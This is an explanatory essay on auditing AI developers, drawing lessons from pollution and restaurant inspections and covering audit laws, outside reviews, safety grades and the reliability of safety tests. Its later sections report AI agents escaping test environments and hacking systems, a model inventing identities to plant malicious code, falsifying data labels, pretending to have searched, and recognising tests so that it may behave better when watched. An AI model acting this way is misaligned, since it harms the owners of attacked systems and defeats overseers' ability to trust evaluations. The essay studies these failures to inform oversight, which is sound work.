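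Back-checks may also work without the other changes. Among factories that still chose and paid their auditors, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked another of their clients. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they did not choose those factories entirely at random. If the effect is real, a regulator that cannot change who pays AI auditors could still make them more honest by repeating some of their tests.

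Higher fees alone probably do not explain the more honest reporting. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income whichever rules applied to a given audit, yet they reported honestly mainly under the new ones. Still, the fee probably had to cover the cost of sampling.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was too weak a baseline, since anyone could have predicted that independent auditors would do better than ones chosen by the factory. Even if so, the effect on emissions was not obvious. The objection is stronger as a warning against applying the 80 percent figure elsewhere. Where audits cost less than the sampling they require, there is a lot of false reporting to remove, and a market with more careful auditors would have less to gain.

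Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The experiment covered only two years, so it is unclear whether the benefits last. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### The case for private auditors

The Gujarat experiment shows that private auditors can report much more honestly when the client doesn't choose or pay them and someone checks their work. The auditors were private firms under both sets of rules, so the experiment is not evidence for replacing private auditors with public inspectors.

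Supporters of private auditing argue that governments can't do all the work themselves. According to Doering, nine large firms alone carry out more than 200,000 food audits and inspections a year. Doering also cites an estimate that private food auditing in the United States is ten times as extensive as the federal government's. A large retailer can also require its suppliers to pass an audit against stricter rules than the FDA's. Jensen Farms' customers could have insisted on chlorinated water that way.

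One argument for using private auditors is that most specialists in a new technology work outside government. But private food auditors did not always have the right expertise. The auditor sent to the peanut plant, for example, was an expert in produce. Primus's president told the committee's staff that his firm lacked the expertise to decide which best practices the industry should adopt. Nestlé's auditors apparently did know what to look for, but they worked for a buyer with its own products to protect.

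Private firms can also pay more than a government salary scale allows. This could matter a great deal for AI, where an auditor may be choosing between auditing a developer and working for one. The nearest evidence comes from the Gujarat experiment, which offered nearly double the usual price and had more audit firms volunteer than it needed. This shows that higher fees attract auditors, but not that private employment attracts better auditors than public employment would.

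There is little evidence on whether private auditors bring about improvements faster than public inspectors. Powell and colleagues describe a trial by the meat processor JBS, in which outside auditors watched workers through video cameras around the clock. The pilot plant improved within days instead of months, and compliance stayed above 99 percent. But the trial had no comparison plant, and the continuous video monitoring, which a public inspectorate could also use, probably explains the result better than the auditing firm's private ownership.

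A private auditor also has a reputation to protect. The American retailer Costco stopped accepting AIB's audits after the peanut outbreak. Duflo and colleagues found some sign that more accurate auditors could charge more even under Gujarat's old system. But reputation was not enough to keep most of those auditors honest.

If a regulator assigned AI auditors, it would probably need to assign them for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business. The regulator would also have to decide what other services an auditor may sell. The man who gave Jensen Farms an audit score of 95 percent had previously worked for the farm as a consultant. An AI auditor hoping for consulting work from a developer would have a reason to be lenient even if the developer had no say in the audit.

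## Third-party audits and public ratings of AI developers today

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly audit. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. Elsewhere in the United States, outsiders examine frontier developers mainly when the developers invite them or the federal government intervenes. No government yet gives developers a public grade. The closest equivalent to a restaurant's posted grade is a set of letter grades from a nonprofit, based on published documents and a questionnaire.

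### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The Act requires audits only of "large frontier developers", whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally capable model would not need an audit, whereas health departments inspect small cafés as well as large chains.

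The law is about catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers cases where the model does this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. It excludes bad medical advice, for example.

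Law firms give different start dates for the law. Cooley gives 1 January 2028, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives 1 January 2027. The Act's duties start on different dates. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027 and publish a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The audit duty also begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if that is later. The developer must then hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report may not appear until 2029.

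Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from paying for a pass, but the developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but does not need a licence.

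The auditor has a strong formal right of access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also describe the methods and information used, and disclose conflicts of interest. The Act does not require a score or a grade.

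Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to two state agencies. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. But the Act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

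The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest developer that needs an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A developer can be liable for failing to hire an auditor or for breaking its own framework. A bad audit result could give the attorney general evidence of a violation, but it is not itself a violation.

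### Auditing a developer against its own rules

Restaurant inspectors apply a health code that the owner did not write. But the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, under which each developer writes its own. The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does next, and how it protects model weights from theft. The Act does not set the level at which a capability becomes dangerous or specify which safeguards are enough.

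A food law written this way would require every restaurant to have a policy on the temperature of hot food but let the owner choose the temperature. A restaurant that chose 115°F would pass with its chicken at 115°F, although New York requires 140°F, while one that chose 150°F would fail with its chicken at 145°F.

An audit like this can still catch a developer that breaks its promises, if those promises are specific enough. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but warns that several developers' frameworks contain statements too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The penalties could make frameworks even vaguer, because developers can be fined for breaking their promises and vague promises are hard to break.

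Developers can also change the standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger levels. They did so before Illinois passed its law, so the law was not the reason. Under that law, a developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

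Trade groups including NetChoice opposed the audits as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or settled safety standards. NYU Stern replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will create demand for expertise. The lack of standards is also a reason for the law's modest approach, because legislators who set a technical threshold now might choose a bad one.

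Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. More auditors would not solve this problem, because even an honest auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its framework without learning whether the model was safe. Jensen Farms scored 96 percent partly because its auditor's score sheet had no deduction for untreated wash water, and a developer's framework could have a similar gap.

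### Other laws and bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but according to NYU Stern, negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law.

| | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | Maximum fine | Start |
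|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yearly audit | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | None required | – | $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | – | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers since August 2026 |

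The European Union's powers are closer to those of a health department. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and restrict its access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

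Those investigations may test how early the Commission can intervene. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers companies' testing of their own models, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model when a pre-deployment audit would take place.

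California has since begun to regulate auditors, though it doesn't yet require developers to hire them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as groundwork for future audit requirements. Illinois already requires developers to hire auditors but has no registry of them.

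Congress could replace the Illinois audits before they begin. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require outside audits nationwide and override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on audits, transparency about risk or incident reporting. The bill had not advanced by September. The Illinois Act already lets a developer comply through a federal rule instead, but only if the federal audits are substantially equivalent or stricter.

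### Government tests before release

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models themselves. In late 2024 they jointly conducted evaluations, rather than audits, of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

In 2026 the US government began to affect model releases directly. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The government later lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July.

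A restaurant owner can look up the health code and work out what score to expect, but the American tests of frontier AI models don't offer that certainty. An executive order in June promised a voluntary assessment scheme, and in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*. If the whole framework is secret, the public can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether officials treat every company alike. There may still be good reasons to keep individual tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and criminals could learn from them.

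In October a federal group called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked for an incident-reporting system, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

The British institute publishes some of its results and names the models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and no one was defending the network. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had already released both models, so the report could help users and other governments prepare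 but could not inform the decision to release them.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has probably done the most thorough outside examination of a developer so far. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress would leave less time to find and fix problems in each new model.

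METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. By October, six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

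METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was.

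METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check most of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its competitors.

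METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and another auditor might have read it differently. King County's restaurant inspectors often disagreed even when they inspected the same kitchen together.

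### What the private report contained

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two.

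In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than the public wording. That wording was not false, just as a New York restaurant that scores 13 does have an A. A single estimate just under a cutoff can't show that anyone adjusted it, but without METR's access, outsiders would not have known how close it was.

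On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company may have been responding to METR, but it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. This is a rare case of a developer changing its public position on a safety threshold soon after an outside review.

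METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, judging that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used Anthropic's models had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic deserves credit for giving critics access and letting them publish, but this also means that the best evidence about outside reviews comes from a company that chose to have them.

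Reviewers have not always had this much access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto after the result is known is worse for the public than the choice Maricopa County gave restaurant managers, who had to accept or refuse a grade before the inspection began. If a developer used such a veto, the public might never learn that a review had taken place.

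Anthropic now uses other evaluators too, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a pledge to work with evaluators doesn't determine which ones a company chooses or what it lets them see.

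### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in internal alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

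OpenAI's decision to act on a bad result matters because companies don't always do so. Peanut Corporation of America shipped products after its own tests had found salmonella. The decision also shows that a developer can hold back a model without an outside auditor or a legal order. But we can't tell from one case how often developers release models despite poor results. Outsiders also can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI had commercial reasons not to release it. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether a decision like this followed the company's framework, though perhaps months later.

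### How thorough was the audit?

Two audits can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. AIB sold both basic and much more thorough food audits, but a customer who heard only that a plant was rated "superior" would not know which kind the plant had received. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an AI audit deserves.

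At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular AI system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. At Level 2, which they recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation.

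At Level 3, auditors would take even less on trust, and at Level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Food auditors might have needed similar scrutiny to discover Peanut Corporation of America's positive salmonella tests.

The levels rate the audit, not the developer, so a careless company that did badly in a Level 2 audit could have a higher audit level than a careful company that did well in a Level 1 audit. A restaurant grade, by contrast, rates the restaurant. A public grade for an AI developer would be easier to interpret if the audit's level appeared beside it. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of Level 2, including interviews and extensive internal data, but it concentrated on one source of risk rather than the whole company.

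Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a new model version can make a conclusion outdated within days. Big changes, such as a release or a serious incident, would trigger a new review. The Illinois audit is yearly, so a developer could release several models between audits.

To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They think alternatives to having the developer pay need urgent study. The Gujarat experiment suggests these are sensible priorities.

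Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or sell related services, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could benefit from wider use of audits. This does not make the proposal wrong. However, no one has yet run a test of the levels like the one in Gujarat, and nobody knows whether two audit teams would assign the same level to the same audit.

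### Letter grades for developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives AI developers letter grades twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, who could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, graded each company in six areas. The institute averaged their grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

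The table compares the latest grades with those in two 2025 editions, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer. A score of 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
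| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | No |

Unlike San Diego's restaurant grades, these grades distinguish between companies, and the graders are willing to give failing grades. The lowest marks are for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. No company scored above a D+ in that category.

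The grades are based on public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey, which are much weaker evidence than an inspection provides. A hygiene grade produced this way would be based on a restaurant's published cleaning policy and the owner's description of the kitchen. The AI grades therefore reflect how open a company is as well as how safe it is. Ten of the 37 headings are about sharing information, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

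The four companies that did not answer also have the four lowest scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) identifies them as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Perhaps companies with worse practices have less to gain from answering. But not answering also lowers the grade directly and leaves the graders with less favourable evidence, so the pattern does not show that these companies are the least safe.

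Some headings concern a company's politics more than its practices. For example, the institute assesses companies on their approach to AI regulation and on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. A customer who only wanted to know whether a company tests its models carefully would learn more from the separate grade for risk assessment, which is a C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

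The grades can also change for reasons other than safety. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year. Its practices may have changed that much, but changes in the headings or in the graders' judgements could have had the same effect. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, only 0.02 below the apparent C+ boundary of 2.3.

There is little sign that the grades have made developers safer. Across the seven companies in both summer editions, the average score rose only from 1.40 to 1.47. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the winter and summer editions, helped by a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that several developers were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, so the law is at least as likely as the grades to explain Meta's improvement. Meanwhile, the four highest-graded companies were weakening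 their pledges to pause.

No study seems to have measured whether customers respond to AI developers' safety grades, as Jin and Leslie did for restaurant hygiene grades using revenue. The effect would be hard to measure because a company's grade changes rarely, and often at about the same time as its models and prices. There is also less reason to expect a response. San Francisco's hygiene scores affected diners' choices when Yelp showed them on restaurants' pages, but someone signing up for a chatbot has to look up the developer's safety grade.

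## How reliable AI safety tests are

In simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked computers outside its assignment in 12 percent of runs, but in under half a percent when the institute stated the limits more clearly. AI safety results can depend on the wording of a test as much as restaurant scores depend on the inspector. Very little evidence exists on whether a model's test results before release match its behaviour afterwards, and some models now recognise many of the tests they are given.

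### Two teams, one model

King County measured disagreement between inspectors by sending two of them into the same kitchen. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study for frontier AI, in which two teams independently run the same safety test on the same model. The closest example is the testing of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI and the AI Security Institute each tested whether the model would attack systems it had no permission to access.

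OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

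OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, includes the institute's results. The institute simulated hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to get malicious code into simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

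The scenarios differed, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's. But a reader would conclude from OpenAI's figure alone that the model stays within its limits, and from the institute's first figure alone that it breaks them about one time in eight.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, also found that the wording of a prompt affected results. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 when told in the prompt what harm inaccurate data would do. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. An auditor can probably learn more from a difference that large between two models than from either model's exact rate.

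The software that connects a model to a test can matter just as much. According to the blogger Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, with the test's default software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's custom software. OpenAI's version let the model reuse its earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test safety, but an auditor who used basic software to test for dangerous abilities could likewise underestimate a model.

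Results also vary with the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test 41.1 percent of the time at the "xhigh" setting and 50.6 percent at "max". The card gives 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", but the news site Forkast reports that Apollo had found 43 percent in a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, a version saved during development. Differences in the version, the setting or the scenarios could explain the gap.

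Even one developer's results can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that the safety scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest scores, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and test questions. Los Angeles created the same problem for researchers when it rewrote its restaurant scoring rules.

### Who grades the answers

A safety test can produce tens of thousands of transcripts, so testers often use another AI model to grade them. They then need to check the grader's accuracy, which simple percentages can overstate.

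For *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two people reviewed 200 actions. One marked 197 as correct and 3 as uncertain, while the other marked 192 as correct and 8 as incorrect. They agreed on 95.5 percent of the actions. But if they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 94.6 percent (0.985 × 0.96), because nearly every label was "correct". Researchers therefore use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

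(95.5 − 94.6) / (100 − 94.6) = 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The same reviewers agreed much more on whether each action was safe, with a kappa of 0.79.

A grader can agree with a human on most labels and still miss every problem. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI grader's safety-risk labels matched the human author's 72.2 percent of the time. Giving every response the most common label would have matched 79.6 percent of the time. The AI grader matched none of the 11 labels where the author had seen a risk, even though its instructions included the behaviour the author expected. The pilot is too small to show how common such failures are, and one person wrote both the test and the reference labels.

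Two AI graders can also agree and still be wrong. In *Before You Continue* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle time-sensitive safety problems, two AI graders agreed on 952 of 986 responses (kappa 0.93). When a person checked labels from another part of the study, the kappa was 0.53. This gap is a reason to have people check a sample of the grades, although it doesn't measure the graders' error because the two figures cover different responses.

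Changing the grading rule can also reorder the models. Under a strict rule for whether an agent's action matched the expected one, models that ranked high on one of *DelegationBench*'s measures tended to rank low on another, with a correlation of −0.76. When human reviewers decided which actions were equivalent, the correlation weakened to −0.21 with one reviewer's labels and −0.39 with the other's, and fewer than half of the pairs of models kept their order. The reviewers checked only 14 to 18 actions per model, too few to establish the right order. A public ranking based on a test like this could reflect the choice of grading rule more than differences between the models.

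### When experts judge safety research

Auditors must also judge things that no automatic test can score, such as whether a proposed safety measure is likely to work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied similar judgements by asking experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research.

Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated how often scores from one pair would favour the same proposal as a researcher in the other pair. The estimate was 53 percent before the discussion, barely better than chance, and 68 percent afterwards, counting only cases where the researchers were strongly confident. The two pairs talked separately, so the improvement did not come simply from researchers persuading the people they were compared with. Some had misread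 a proposal the first time, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77 percent. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60 percent of them, and several other leading models did about as well as guessing. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance.

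For audits, the 53 percent may be more relevant than the 77 percent, because an auditor can't leave out the hard cases. A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and also objected that the model was allowed little reasoning and no web search. Professional auditors would have more time and might agree more often. The results still support King County's method of separate scoring followed by discussion.

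### Whether the results predict behaviour after release

Health researchers can compare inspection scores with later outbreaks, even if the link they find is weak. Very few people have compared an AI model's pre-release test results with its behaviour after release, and no published study seems to have linked test results to serious harm.

The most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about its use of tools.

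OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues instead took ordinary conversations between users and the previous model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted the misbehaviour.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, and replayed conversations did so 92 percent of the time. Both figures rest on few cases, because the difficult prompts cover only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and the study covers only a few releases. OpenAI also rejects those prompts as a guide to average behaviour, since they are designed to find weaknesses. They can still do that well even if they are poor at forecasting.

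Replaying conversations did less well against a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

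The worst forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. However, the same kind of AI grader produced both the forecasts and the later measurements. If the grader missed something in both, the forecast would look accurate anyway.

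Replay is also poorly suited to rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations, the chance that a million replayed conversations include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = about 10 percent.

A developer could therefore get a perfect test result and still, with enough users, see the failure within days. The catastrophes covered by the Illinois law could be even rarer, or could arise only when a new model gets abilities or tools that were not needed in old conversations. Difficult and artificial tests are still necessary to check for those catastrophes.

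Developers also remove some of the evidence when they withhold models that test poorly. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, so nobody can check whether those results would have predicted problems after release. If the worst-scoring models never reach the public, tests may look less predictive than they are, just as inspections may predict outbreaks poorly because inspectors make owners fix the worst hazards.

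Outside auditors seldom have access to a developer's private conversations with users, but they could use public ones. Using WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted 63.9 percent of the time which of two models would do better. Their predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may be less useful for testing other companies' models.

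### When a model recognises the test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. They can show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. They can also search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it is being tested. A broader measure, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", counts any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Williams and colleagues used all three on GPT-5.2.

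| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A model classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning mentions grading or monitoring | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that the tests were easy to recognise, but not that GPT-5.2 was thinking about being tested during them. Clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name typical of coding tests. The other rows better reflect what the model was thinking, but they miss anything it did not write down.

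Other developers have the same problem. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Test awareness also seems to be increasing in OpenAI's recent models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, argues that equal scores are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He is right if the newer model behaves better when it recognises a test, but recognising tests doesn't by itself prove that it does. Apollo was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, saying the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either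 direction, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

A model that recognises a test, like a kitchen warned of an inspection, may behave better than usual. Even a surprise audit would not prevent this, because the model can recognise the test from its content.

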